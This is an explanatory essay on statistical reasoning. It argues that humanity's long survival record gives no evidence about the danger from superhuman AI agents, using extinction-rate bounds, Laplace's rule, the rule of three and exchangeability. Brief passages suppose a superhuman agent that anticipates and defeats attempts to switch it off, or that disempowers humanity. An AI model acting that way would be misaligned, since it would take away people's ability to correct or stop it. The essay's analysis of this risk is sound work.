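# Humanity's survival record and its lack of exposure to superhuman artificial agents

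## What does humanity's survival record show?

*Homo sapiens* has survived for some 300,000 years, or about 3,000 centuries. Some people infer from this record that extinction in the next century is very unlikely, whatever the threat, and they apply the inference to artificial intelligence (AI) as they would to asteroids or plagues. The objection is that no artificial agent more capable than organised humanity has ever existed, so none has had the chance to harm us. Our survival through centuries without such agents may therefore be little evidence of how we would fare in a century with them.

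A *superhuman agent* is a non-human system that pursues goals and is more capable than organised humanity at the tasks that decide a contest for control. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not one, because skill at chess does not decide such a contest. *Disempowerment* is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, with or without extinction. A record of survival shows only that humanity has avoided extinction, because people could live on for a very long time under arrangements they had no power to change.

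An *exposure* is an occasion on which a hazard was present and could have done the harm in question. A *trial* is one unit of observation that counts as a chance for an event to happen or not. Each throw of a die is clearly one trial, but for a species someone has to choose the unit, usually a year or a century.

Statisticians have two ways of turning such observations into a probability, and *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (Stern, 2023) explains why both are hard to apply to human extinction. The older approach, frequentism, estimates a probability by counting how often something happens in a collection of repeated events. Human extinction could happen only once, so there is no such collection. Sometimes a related series of events can be used instead. The French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used the craters on the Moon, which record how often large rocks pass near Earth,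 to estimate the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at around 1 in 300 million.

The Bayesian approach starts instead from a *prior*, the probability one gives a hypothesis before considering the record, and revises it using the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed record if the hypothesis were true. A hypothesis can have a high likelihood and still be improbable. A two-headed coin is certain to land heads ten times in a row, but someone who sees ten heads may still doubt that the coin has two heads, because such coins are rare. Stern notes that priors about extinction are rather subjective and that few observations could correct them.

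### The 2019 bound

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) made the best-known attempt to quantify extinction risk from the survival record, in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They wanted the total risk from natural causes, including causes nobody has thought of yet, so they used only how long humans have lasted instead of adding up estimates for asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards.

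Their model has a single unknown, the extinction rate μ, which is the chance per year that humanity dies out. They hold it constant over time, since fossil studies of many groups of organisms suggest that a constant risk is a good approximation. The probability of surviving for t years is then

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt),

where T is the total lifespan of the species. Fix t at the length of the record, let μ vary, and the same expression gives the likelihood of each value of μ. Suppose the rate were 1 in 10,000 a year. A species would then last 200,000 years with probability e^(−20), or about two in a billion, and the fact that we are here counts very heavily against that rate. At 1 in a million a year the probability is about 82%, and the record counts hardly at all against it.

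The upper bound on the extinction rate depends on how improbable a survival record one is willing to accept. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors compare each rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year, at which 200,000 years of survival is almost certain. For an annual extinction rate μ and t years of survival, the likelihood falls to a tenth of the baseline when e^(−μt) = 0.1, or μ = 2.303/t. For t = 200,000, μ is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 87,000 a year. If a rate is ruled out only when its relative likelihood falls to one in a million, the numerator becomes 13.8 and the bound rises to about 1 in 14,000 a year.

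The bound tightens in proportion to the length of the record. The figure of 200,000 years rests on fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia. A find from Morocco, with a somewhat more primitive braincase, is about 315,000 years old. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* gives a record of about 2 million years, but that record includes human species that are now extinct. The yearly figures below come from the paper, and the percentages per century are converted from them.

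| Start of the record | Length (years) | Bound at relative likelihood 0.1 | Bound at relative likelihood one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year (0.12% a century) | 1 in 14,000 a year (0.7% a century) |
| Modern humans, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 a year (0.07% a century) | 1 in 23,000 a year (0.4% a century) |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 a year (0.012% a century) | 1 in 140,000 a year (0.07% a century) |

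These figures are upper bounds. The record fits a rate much lower than 1 in 87,000 at least as well, so that figure should not be quoted as the yearly risk of extinction. Whether a relative likelihood of 0.1 means a 10% probability that the true rate is higher depends on the prior. It does if every value of μ is treated as equally plausible at the start, and the expected rate is then 1/t, or 1 in 200,000 a year for the shortest record. Someone with strong independent grounds for expecting a high rate would get different results.

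The bound for natural hazards is consistent with other evidence. The highest median estimate of mammal extinction rates from fossils is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well below both of the bounds from the 200,000-year record. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit Earth about once in 6 million years, and the lava floods that geologists link to mass extinctions occur about once in 32 million. Volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres are more frequent than the stricter bound, recurring every 17,000 years by a recent estimate. But humans have survived eruptions of that size, and it is doubtful that they threaten the whole species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether survivorship bias could have distorted the bound, and judged a large distortion unlikely.

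### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace's rule of succession gives a similar answer more quickly. Under this rule, if an event has happened s times in n trials, its probability on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For an event that has never happened, this is 1/(n + 2). The formula follows from a prior that treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n trials without the event, each candidate probability p has likelihood (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of p weighted by that likelihood is 1/(n + 2).

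If each century counts as a trial, Laplace's rule puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1 in 2,002, or 0.05%, for a record of 2,000 centuries, and at 1 in 3,002, or 0.033%, for a record of 3,000. The first figure matches the exponential model's expected rate of 1 in 200,000 a year because both use the same data and nearly the same priors. Both percentages are below the 0.12% ceiling because Laplace's rule gives an average, while the ceiling is a value the true rate probably does not exceed.

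Laplace's rule gives any event a probability of 1/2 before any trials. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this as typically too high for unprecedented events and recommends choosing the initial probability from comparable cases or common sense. The initial 1/2 largely determines the result after one or two trials, but has almost no influence after 3,000.

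The answer can also depend on the unit of time. A single century without the event gives a chance of 1 in 3 for the next century if it is treated as one trial, but about 1 in 2 if it is treated as a hundred yearly trials. For 3,000 centuries, the choice makes no visible difference. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, addresses this inconsistency in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. It adds that the rule does especially badly when observation has been short and background knowledge points to a long wait.

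None of this is a problem when applying the rule to humanity's natural extinction, where there are thousands of trials. But using the rule still requires assuming that the next century resembles the earlier ones in the respects that matter, because the formula cannot account for a hazard that first appears partway through the series.

### The scope of the bound

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state the same condition, that their bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over the past few hundred thousand years. If a risk has fallen, perhaps because people now live on every continent and store food, the bound still holds and the current risk is further below it. The bound does not hold for risks that have risen or are new. In the abstract, they say they can offer no similar guarantee for dangers such as climate change and nuclear or biological warfare.

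If the extinction rate μ changes over time, the chance of surviving to the present depends on its average over the whole period. The record therefore limits the *past average*, and that limit applies to the coming century only if the rate then is no higher. A rise near the end of a long record barely changes the average. The paper's example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, during which President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end in human extinction, the risk for that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the loosest bound from the 200,000-year record. Yet adding such a year to the record changes the probability of surviving all of it by only about 0.03%. Kennedy's odds may have been far too high, but 200,000 years of survival provide no evidence either way.

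The bound is still somewhat useful for an old hazard that modern conditions have made worse. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a naturally arising disease above 1 in 1,000 has to hold that modern life has multiplied the ancestral risk by at least 14 (or by 870, on the tightest bound). That is a substantial claim, and one can ask for evidence that a mechanism such as air travel has raised the risk that much. This method works only for hazards that already posed a risk to our ancestors.

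At the end of the paper, the authors caution against using their result to dismiss what later technologies could bring. Their examples are biotechnology and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with competence across the whole range of human intellectual work. They note that a century ago the danger from nuclear weapons or a changing climate might have seemed extremely implausible. Their warning does not include an estimate of the risk from AI.

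Toby Ord, one of the three, did publish an estimate in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" over the next century at 1 in 10, more than eighty times the 0.12% ceiling he had helped to calculate a year earlier. The two numbers do not conflict, since they concern different hazards. The ceiling does not support the estimate either. Stern classes Ord's figures as subjective priors that no related observations have confirmed, and would himself rank extinction through AI much lower.

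### From survival to AI

In *Red-teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer named Zed explicitly infers from humanity's survival that AI risk is low. Zed argues that insurers can price risks because their actuarial tables contain base rates, the frequencies with which things have happened in the past. Because the base rate for human extinction is zero, Zed writes, "any attempt to estimate the existential threat from technology ought to start from zero". Zed concedes that this is only mild comfort, as the past is a limited guide to the future.

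This argument makes two separate errors. The first is to treat a count of zero extinctions as a rate of zero. On Laplace's rule, 3,000 uneventful centuries still leave a chance of about 1 in 3,000 for the next, and the 2019 model leaves a whole range of rates open. This correction is small, and a sceptic could accept it with almost no change in position. The larger error is to move from "human extinction" to "the existential threat from technology". The frequency comes from centuries in which nearly all the danger was natural, and Zed applies it to a danger that was absent from them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rule out exactly this extension. Zed also has reasons for doubt that do not depend on the base rate, including the poor accuracy of forecasts beyond ten years and the number of assumptions that most disaster scenarios chain together.

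In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argue that natural causes are unlikely to drive humanity extinct in the next century, because nature has changed little in 10,000 years and has not killed us off in those 100 centuries. They mention that a naive application of Laplace's law would put the chance of such an extinction at around 1% at most (1 in 102, by the rule). They then contrast nature with human activity, which could cause extinction in several ways, including through catastrophic AI developments. They use the survival record to argue that the danger, if there is one, lies with human activity, so quoting their 1% as a limit on AI risk reverses their argument.

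Most sceptics of AI risk may not be relying on the survival record at all. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI debate 11 who were not for eight weeks. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. By the end, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 20%. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the sceptics as "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which would make rapid human extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often gone extinct because a more intelligent one arrived.

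The sceptics' 0.12% equals the per-century ceiling from the 200,000-year record, apparently by coincidence. An expectation of slow change resembles the survival inference but has different consequences. Someone who extended the ceiling on natural risk to AI would put the chance of extinction over the next thousand years at no more than about 1.2%. The median sceptic gave 30% for that longer period, but for a wider set of outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being.

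## What can a record say about a hazard that was never present?

The extinction rate μ in the 2019 model lumps together everything that could kill off the species. Superhuman agents need a term of their own before anyone can ask what the survival record implies about them:

μ = μ₀ + rq.

The first term, μ₀, is the part of the rate due to natural causes such as asteroids, eruptions and disease. The *arrival rate* r is how many superhuman agents appear per year. The *loss probability* q is the chance that one exposure to a superhuman agent ends in human disempowerment. If such an agent appeared once a century on average, and one in five exposures ended in disempowerment, r would be 0.01, q would be 0.2, and their product would add 0.2% a year to the total rate. Nuclear weapons and other inventions would need further terms, but these would not affect the argument.

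The rate rq measures disempowerment, not extinction, but the calculations below assume that the record would show every loss. Without this assumption, the record would be even weaker evidence about q, because it could miss some losses.

### The likelihood with no exposures

If superhuman agents had appeared about once every thousand years throughout prehistory, humanity would have met some 200 of them over 200,000 years. If q were 10%, the chance of surviving all 200 would be 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion, so our survival would be overwhelming evidence that q was below 10%.

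In general, a species that survives one exposure with probability 1 − q survives two with probability (1 − q)², and E of them with probability (1 − q)^E, if the exposures are independent and equally dangerous. The likelihood of the whole record is then

e^(−μ₀t) × (1 − q)^E.

The 2019 bound is based on the first factor. The second factor depends on the number of exposures, E, and does not contain t. If no superhuman agent has ever existed, E = 0, and (1 − q)⁰ equals 1 for every q. Our chance of lasting these 300,000 years would therefore be the same whether such agents were certain to defeat us (q = 1) or harmless (q = 0).

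Bayes's rule gives the consequence for belief. The *posterior*, the probability one gives a hypothesis after taking the record into account, is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and divided by the average likelihood over all the hypotheses. Here the likelihood is the same for every q, so it cancels:

P(q | record) = P(q).

The posterior for q equals the prior because the record contains no exposures to superhuman agents. This holds even without the assumption that exposures are independent and equally dangerous. Another 3,000 centuries without a superhuman agent would also leave everyone's estimate of q unchanged. The result does require that learning about μ₀ gives no reason to revise q. Someone who thinks that a general human toughness protects us against both plagues and rival agents has linked μ₀ to q, and would need to defend that link.

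The record does contain evidence about r. The likelihood of seeing no arrivals in t years is e^(−rt), the same expression as before with r in place of μ, so the looser of the 2019 tests puts the average past arrival rate below 1 in 87,000 a year. That average is a poor guide to a century in which people are trying to build such agents. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, faced a similar problem in estimating how soon computer programs might do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. He began his count in 1956, when AI research started, reasoning that earlier years without such programs are very weak evidence about the chance of success once people were trying.

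In any case, a low r would not be evidence about q. A man who has lived in Ireland for sixty years without meeting a cobra has good evidence that cobras are rare there, but none about his chances of surviving a bite.

### Bounds from events that have not happened

Doctors often have to judge a risk from a clean record, because a new treatment may have harmed nobody so far. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), use the name "zero-numerator problem" for the task of estimating the probability of an event that could happen but is absent from the data. The usual method is to ask how high the risk could be before the clean record became surprising. If "surprising" means a probability below 5%, the highest acceptable q is the solution of (1 − q)^E = 0.05, which is

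q = 1 − 0.05^(1/E).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for any chosen threshold, with small trials of new therapies in mind. They warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients came to no harm. The table shows the formula's upper bound on q after various numbers of exposures, none of which ended in a loss. The last column shows a common approximation, 3/E.

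| Exposures without a loss (E) | 95% upper bound on q | Approximation 3/E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | undefined |
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

The formula fails at E = 0 because it divides by zero, but the equation behind it still applies. With no exposures, the likelihood is 1 for every value of q. It never falls to 0.05, so the method excludes no value of q and the bound is 100%.

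This approximation is called the *rule of three*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so qE is about 3 when the risk is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended that surgeons use it whenever a published series reports no complications. They advise using it for more than 30 cases, but it is close even for 20, where it gives an upper limit of 15% and the exact figure is 14%.

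Keyhole surgery was then spreading quickly, and some surgeons claimed series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch and colleagues examined well-known reports on the removal of appendixes and gall bladders. No patient in these reports had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper bound on the risk of an injury that severe ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend keyhole removal of the appendix based on a single study.

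The rule is still in use. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, describes it as a regulatory requirement for side effects that do not appear in a drug's trials, and adds that it can make some of these effects look more common than they are.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson's *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* defines the denominator of a risk estimate as the number of opportunities for, or exposures to, the risk. Its first example is a hospital that is short of heart monitors and starts placing low-risk patients on ordinary wards. After six months and 100 such patients, none has had a cardiac arrest, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk of 3/100, or 3%. Patients who had a monitor under the old policy are not counted, however many there were, because they were never exposed to the risk of going without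 one.

Suppose a surgeon has performed 1,000 appendix operations without a death and has never transplanted a heart. For appendix operations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the death rate. For heart transplants, E is zero and the bound is 100%. Telling a transplant patient that the surgeon has operated 1,000 times and never lost anyone would be true but misleading. The patient might still reason that someone careful with one operation is probably careful with another, but that is a judgement about how much the two operations have in common, which the number of appendix operations can't settle.

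An upper bound of 100% does not imply that q is high. Quigley and colleagues stress that the rule of three describes a worst case, and they propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate, where n is the number of exposures. For the hospital, this gives 0.4% instead of 3%. With no patients, both formulas are undefined.

Using the bound as an estimate is not always cautious either, as a case from Winkler and colleagues shows. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Taking the rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate, based partly on advice from medical experts, gave a 5.3% chance. Overstating the false-positive rate had made the danger to Casey look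 smaller. Someone who planned for superhuman agents by setting q at 100% "to be safe" could make a similar mistake by concluding that no preparation for their arrival could help.

### A new hazard inside a long record

In the hospital example, the clean record at least began when the hazard did. Humanity's record is much longer than the history of many modern dangers, and its length can make it seem to rule out more than it does. As Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out, the record limits only the average extinction rate. It is easier to see what the record permits by using the *cumulative hazard*, which is the sum of the yearly rates over all the years. At the 0.1 likelihood bound, the cumulative hazard is 2.3, and the likelihood is the same however that total is distributed over the years.

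A cumulative hazard of 2.3 spread evenly over 200,000 years is the familiar 1 in 87,000 a year. But if nature contributed almost nothing and the rest came from a single hazard that is 50 years old, that hazard could be as high as 2.3/50, or 4.6% a year, without the total exceeding 2.3. At that rate, humanity would have about a 1% chance of lasting another century. The limit would be 0.23% a year for a hazard that is 1,000 years old and 23% a year for one that is 10 years old.

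Someone who knew only that humanity had survived the past 50 years would also arrive at a bound of 4.6%. The other 199,950 years do not tighten the bound on this hazard, because it was absent from all of them. A hazard that starts tomorrow has so far contributed nothing to the cumulative total, whatever its rate will be, so the record does not limit that rate at all.

Some real hazards are nearly this new. *Extinction of the human species* notes that the science and technology of the last century made it possible to build nuclear bombs and to coordinate their use on a large scale. There are good reasons to put the annual risk of extinction from nuclear weapons far below 4.6%, such as doubts that even a full-scale war would kill everyone, but humanity's 200,000 years of survival are not one of those reasons.

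### Why no exposures does not mean 50%

Before any trials, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 50% because it assumes a uniform prior, whose mean is 50%. A lack of evidence about superhuman agents therefore doesn't by itself mean that our chance of losing to one is 50%.

Davidson got the same figure when he applied the rule to AI research. Under the rule, the field had a 50% chance of full success in its first year. He called this "implausibly high" and instead chose a starting chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, based on other ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to build and on developments that had transformed work and society. He describes these choices as highly subjective.

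The supposedly neutral answer also depends on how one divides up the question. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four layers of protection against extremely powerful AI. The science may prove too hard for anyone to build it, or humanity may ban the research. If neither happens, the systems may have goals that keep them from destroying us, or we may reliably detect and disable the ones that would. The first two layers keep such AI from arriving, and the last two prevent a loss if it does, which is much the same division as r and q. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Someone who claims to have no evidence might give each layer an even chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones have failed, and so put the chance of destruction at 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. With the same justification, someone else might apply even odds directly to destruction and put it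 at 50%.

Other inputs give a wider range of results. If each layer has a 90% chance of holding, the chance of destruction is 0.01%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. The last two layers, which correspond roughly to q, give a 1% chance of a loss after arrival in the first case and 81% in the second. The match with q is rough because the paper does not count political control by AI as destruction if people keep a good deal of autonomy in their own lives. The survival record is equally likely under all of these numbers. Cappelen and colleagues reject the most optimistic set and think the chance of destruction is at least 5%, but they base this on the particular weaknesses of each layer.

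Two people might estimate q before learning how old the species is. One starts at 0.1% because she expects that people could always switch a superhuman agent off, and the other starts at 30% because he expects such an agent to anticipate the attempt. Both then learn that humanity has survived for 300,000 years with no superhuman agent present, and both correctly keep their original estimates. To settle their disagreement, they would have to discuss whether people could switch such an agent off.

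Both of them could instead set their opinions aside and adopt a *noninformative* prior, one meant to express no view, but there are several to choose from. The choice rarely matters with plenty of data, but it can matter a lot when the data contain no events. Winkler and colleagues compare the uniform prior with others that are also symmetrical around 50% but put more weight near 0 and 1. After ten trials without an event, the uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the true value is below 24%. More extreme priors in the family can bring that bound as close to zero as one likes. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour the uniform prior among noninformative priors, and show that it is one of only two common choices that agree with the rule of three. Their argument is about which prior to combine with a run of trials. When there are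 no trials, all the symmetrical priors have a mean of 50%, but only because they are symmetrical.

Winkler and colleagues recommend an *informative* prior instead, one that openly includes whatever people already know. They illustrate this with the contrast agents that radiologists use. An established agent is known to cause a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the 167 patients given a new agent has had such a reaction. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. A uniform prior gives nearly the same limit, but it also implies that, before the first patient, the new agent was as likely as not to harm more than half the people who received it, which no radiologist would have believed.

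A more sensible prior might have a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the true risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the mean falls to 0.022% and the 95% limit to 0.11%. Without those patients, the estimate would stay at 0.15%, which would still be useful because it rests on long experience with a similar product.

Nobody has that kind of experience with an earlier superhuman agent. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that medical regulators work with adverse events that doctors have defined and observed in individuals and populations, whereas nobody has yet imagined many of the harms that the most advanced AI might cause. A prior for q therefore has to rest on looser comparisons and on arguments about how such agents would behave. The two people above, who differ by a factor of 300, may both have thought carefully about those comparisons and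 arguments.

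## Can centuries without the hazard be counted as trials?

Someone who trusts the survival record can argue that each century is one trial of extinction from *any cause*, so the lack of exposure to superhuman agents does not matter. Humanity has survived about 3,000 such trials, and on this view, one can draw a conclusion from them without listing the causes.

Life insurers reason in much the same way. They can price a policy for a forty-year-old from the share of forty-year-olds who die each year, without knowing what will kill any particular one. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors also relied on this reasoning when they used the length of the record to cover natural hazards nobody has thought of.

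New dangers do not obviously invalidate the count, because many earlier dangers were also unprecedented when they came, and humanity has so far survived them all. People moved onto continents with unfamiliar diseases, caught infections from the animals they began to farm, crowded into cities and later built nuclear weapons. A superhuman agent would be another such danger.

If this is right, even a *zero-exposure period*, a time when a hazard did not exist, can count as a series of trials.

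### Exchangeable trials

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out in the 1930s when past trials can inform the next one. A series of trials is *exchangeable* for a person if rearranging the results makes no difference to how probable that person thinks they are. Six tosses of a coin with heads on the first and fourth must be exactly as probable as six with heads on the second and last. In symbols,

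P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = x_σ(1), …, Xₙ = x_σ(n))

for every way σ of reordering the n results.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, and *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough* (2026) points out that this weakness makes learning possible. Someone who knows a coin's bias and regards the tosses as independent learns nothing about the next toss from a hundred heads, but someone who doesn't know the bias can treat the tosses as exchangeable and learn a great deal.

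De Finetti proved that an endless exchangeable series is equivalent to tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias p. The probability of a particular series of n tosses with h heads is then

∫₀¹ pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ f(p) dp,

where f(p) is the prior over the possible biases. If f is uniform, this leads to Laplace's rule. Anyone who applies the rule to 3,000 past centuries and the next one has therefore assumed that all 3,001 are exchangeable.

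*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes the theorem as a solution to Hume's problem of induction, the question of why the future should resemble the past. But the theorem helps only people who already judge their trials to be exchangeable, and philosophers have disagreed about when they should. According to Huttegger's *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), Laplace and the early Rudolf Carnap thought that anyone who knows nothing about the underlying structure ought to assume symmetries such as exchangeability. De Finetti regarded exchangeability as a personal judgement that requires knowledge of the situation. On his view, people who use a rule like Laplace's while denying the assumption behind it are "simply inconsistent".

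What the assumption implies is easier to see with islands than with centuries, because a species can die out only once. Suppose there are 3,001 islands, each with its own people. One island has a superhuman agent on it, and the others have only the usual dangers. After a century, an observer learns that the people of exactly one island have died out. If she treats the islands as exchangeable, she must give the island with the agent a 1 in 3,001 chance of being the one, the same as any other. She would do so only if she already believed that the agent added nothing to the danger, which is the point in dispute.

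If she had no idea which island had the agent, she could treat all 3,001 alike, even though one was very different. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) explains that de Finetti meant exchangeability to express a person's information, not a physical property of the series. The any-cause argument is therefore sound for the next century only until we know something relevant that sets that century apart.

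An insurer may charge a forty-year-old the standard premium until he mentions that he has taken up parachuting from cliffs. The insurer's mortality figures include deaths from cliff parachuting, but hardly any of the people they cover had ever tried it, so the figures are a poor guide to his risk. Humanity's survival record has the same limitation as evidence about superhuman agents. People are now trying to build one, which was not true in the first 3,000 centuries of human existence, though nobody knows whether the coming century will contain one.

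### Two kinds of century

De Finetti also considered trials that are similar but not interchangeable. With two different coins, someone might reorder the tosses of each coin but not swap a toss of one for a toss of the other. This is *partial exchangeability*. *The role of exchangeability in causal inference* (2020) applies it to medical studies, where researchers might treat patients as comparable only within groups that share a treatment and background characteristics.

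Tosses of one coin can still be evidence about the other when a prior links their biases, as Huttegger explains. If both coins came from the same workshop, a long run of heads on the first is a reason to expect heads on the second. Similarly, centuries without superhuman agents could in principle be evidence about centuries with them, but the strength of that evidence depends on a link that has to be assumed in advance.

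Suppose a woman gives an even chance to the hypothesis that centuries with a superhuman agent are exactly as dangerous as the rest. If they are not, she puts the chance of disaster in such a century at 20%. After 3,000 uneventful centuries without an agent, her estimate for a century with one is

0.5 × 1/3,002 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 10.02%.

Ten times as many uneventful centuries would lower her estimate to 10.00%, and no number of them could lower it further. Those centuries are equally probable whether or not the two kinds of century are alike, so they give her no reason to change her initial 50% confidence that the two kinds are alike. Starting with 90% confidence instead would by itself lower her estimate to 2.03%.

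### The reference-class problem

Choosing which past cases to count is an old problem in the philosophy of probability. The chance of an outcome in a new case is estimated from its frequency in a set of past cases, called a *reference class*, and the next century could belong to several. The table applies Laplace's rule to three of them. The last estimate is conditional on a superhuman agent arriving.

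| Reference class | Completed centuries | Chance of extinction in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| All centuries of *Homo sapiens* | about 3,000 | 0.03% |
| Centuries after 1945 | fewer than one | 55% (from 81 yearly trials) |
| Centuries with superhuman agents | none | 50% |

The last two figures are not credible because they mostly reflect the rule's starting probability of one half. The 0.03% figure is the only one based on plenty of data, but nearly all of those data come from centuries without nuclear weapons, and all of them come from centuries without superhuman agents.

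Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other accounts of probability have their own versions of the reference class problem, which philosophers usually treat as a problem for frequentists. These accounts include subjectivism, which defines a probability as a person's degree of belief. A Bayesian who wants to base a prior on past cases still has to choose which cases to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that changing the interpretation of probability does not help. It argues that the hard part is working out which objective facts should constrain our degrees of belief.

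*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone estimating many individual probabilities at once, but cannot solve it for a single individual. A bank with a million borrowers can check whether its classes predict defaults well overall, but we can't do this with the next century because there is only one.

A common rule is to use the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics, but that class can still be too broad to be relevant. For the first patient to reach a hospital with an unknown virus, it may be everyone the hospital admitted last year, most of whom came in with broken bones, chest pains or for childbirth. Their death rate, however accurate, is a poor guide to this patient's chances. A defender of the survival inference could cite the rule to justify counting all centuries, since there are no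 statistics on centuries with superhuman agents, but the record of all centuries may be a poor guide to the risk from such agents for the same reason.

The any-cause argument does suggest a better class, dangers that were new when they appeared. If humanity has survived ten of these, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next will be fatal, and if it has survived a hundred, the chance is 1 in 102. Both are much higher than 1 in 3,002 because the trials are now new dangers instead of centuries. The estimate also depends on what qualifies as a new danger, including whether crowded cities and gunpowder belong in the same class as an opponent with goals of its own.

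### When the count should start

Davidson also had to choose which years to count when he estimated how soon someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which need not be a superhuman agent. He generalised Laplace's rule so that the user has to choose four inputs openly.

The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success on the first trial. Davidson's central value is 1/300 for a year of AI research.

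The number of *virtual successes* controls how quickly failures lower that estimate. Laplace's rule starts from one virtual success and one virtual failure, before any real trials are counted. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success is the same as starting from one success and 299 failures. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example with a starting chance of 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten, because ten represent a firmer initial opinion. Davidson prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

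If the first-trial probability is 1/N, there are v virtual successes and n trials have failed, the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(N + n/v).

Setting N = 2 and v = 1 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central starting value is 1/300 per year. With one virtual success and 64 years of failure, from 1956 to 2020, the chance for the next year falls only slightly, to 1/364. Davidson concludes that the absence of AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arriving soon, and that a very low forecast would have to come mainly from a low starting estimate.

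The *regime start-time* is the date before which failure is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. A thousand years without a house on a meadow is good evidence that houses do not appear there by themselves, but it is almost no evidence about next year if a builder has just bought the land. Davidson's main choice is 1956, when the Dartmouth conference launched AI as a field.

With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(N + n + m − 1). If trials are counted from 1956, the chance for the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. If they are counted from 300,000 years ago, it is 16/300,315, or 0.005%, nearly 800 times lower. The table's figures for other dates are Davidson's, and those in the last column apply his formula to the age of our species.

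| First-trial probability | 2000 | 1956 | 1650 | 5000 BC | 300,000 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% | 0.005% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% | 0.005% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% | 0.005% |

In the table, the first-trial probability matters a good deal when the count starts in 1956 but not at all when it starts 300,000 years ago, because the many failures then outweigh every other input. An optimist and a pessimist about AI research would get the same answer, based almost entirely on years before computers existed.

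Davidson considers a case for starting the count in 5000 BC. People have tried to automate parts of their work since society began, and AGI would automate all of it, so perhaps they have been working toward AGI all along. He calls the resulting forecast for 2036, about 0.2%, misleading because it gives ancient and modern years the same chance of producing AGI, although technology now advances much faster. He corrects this by giving less weight to years with fewer people, slower economic growth or slower technological progress. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as 139 to 220 modern ones, depending on the measure. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast rises to about 3%, not far below the 4.2% from a start in 1956.

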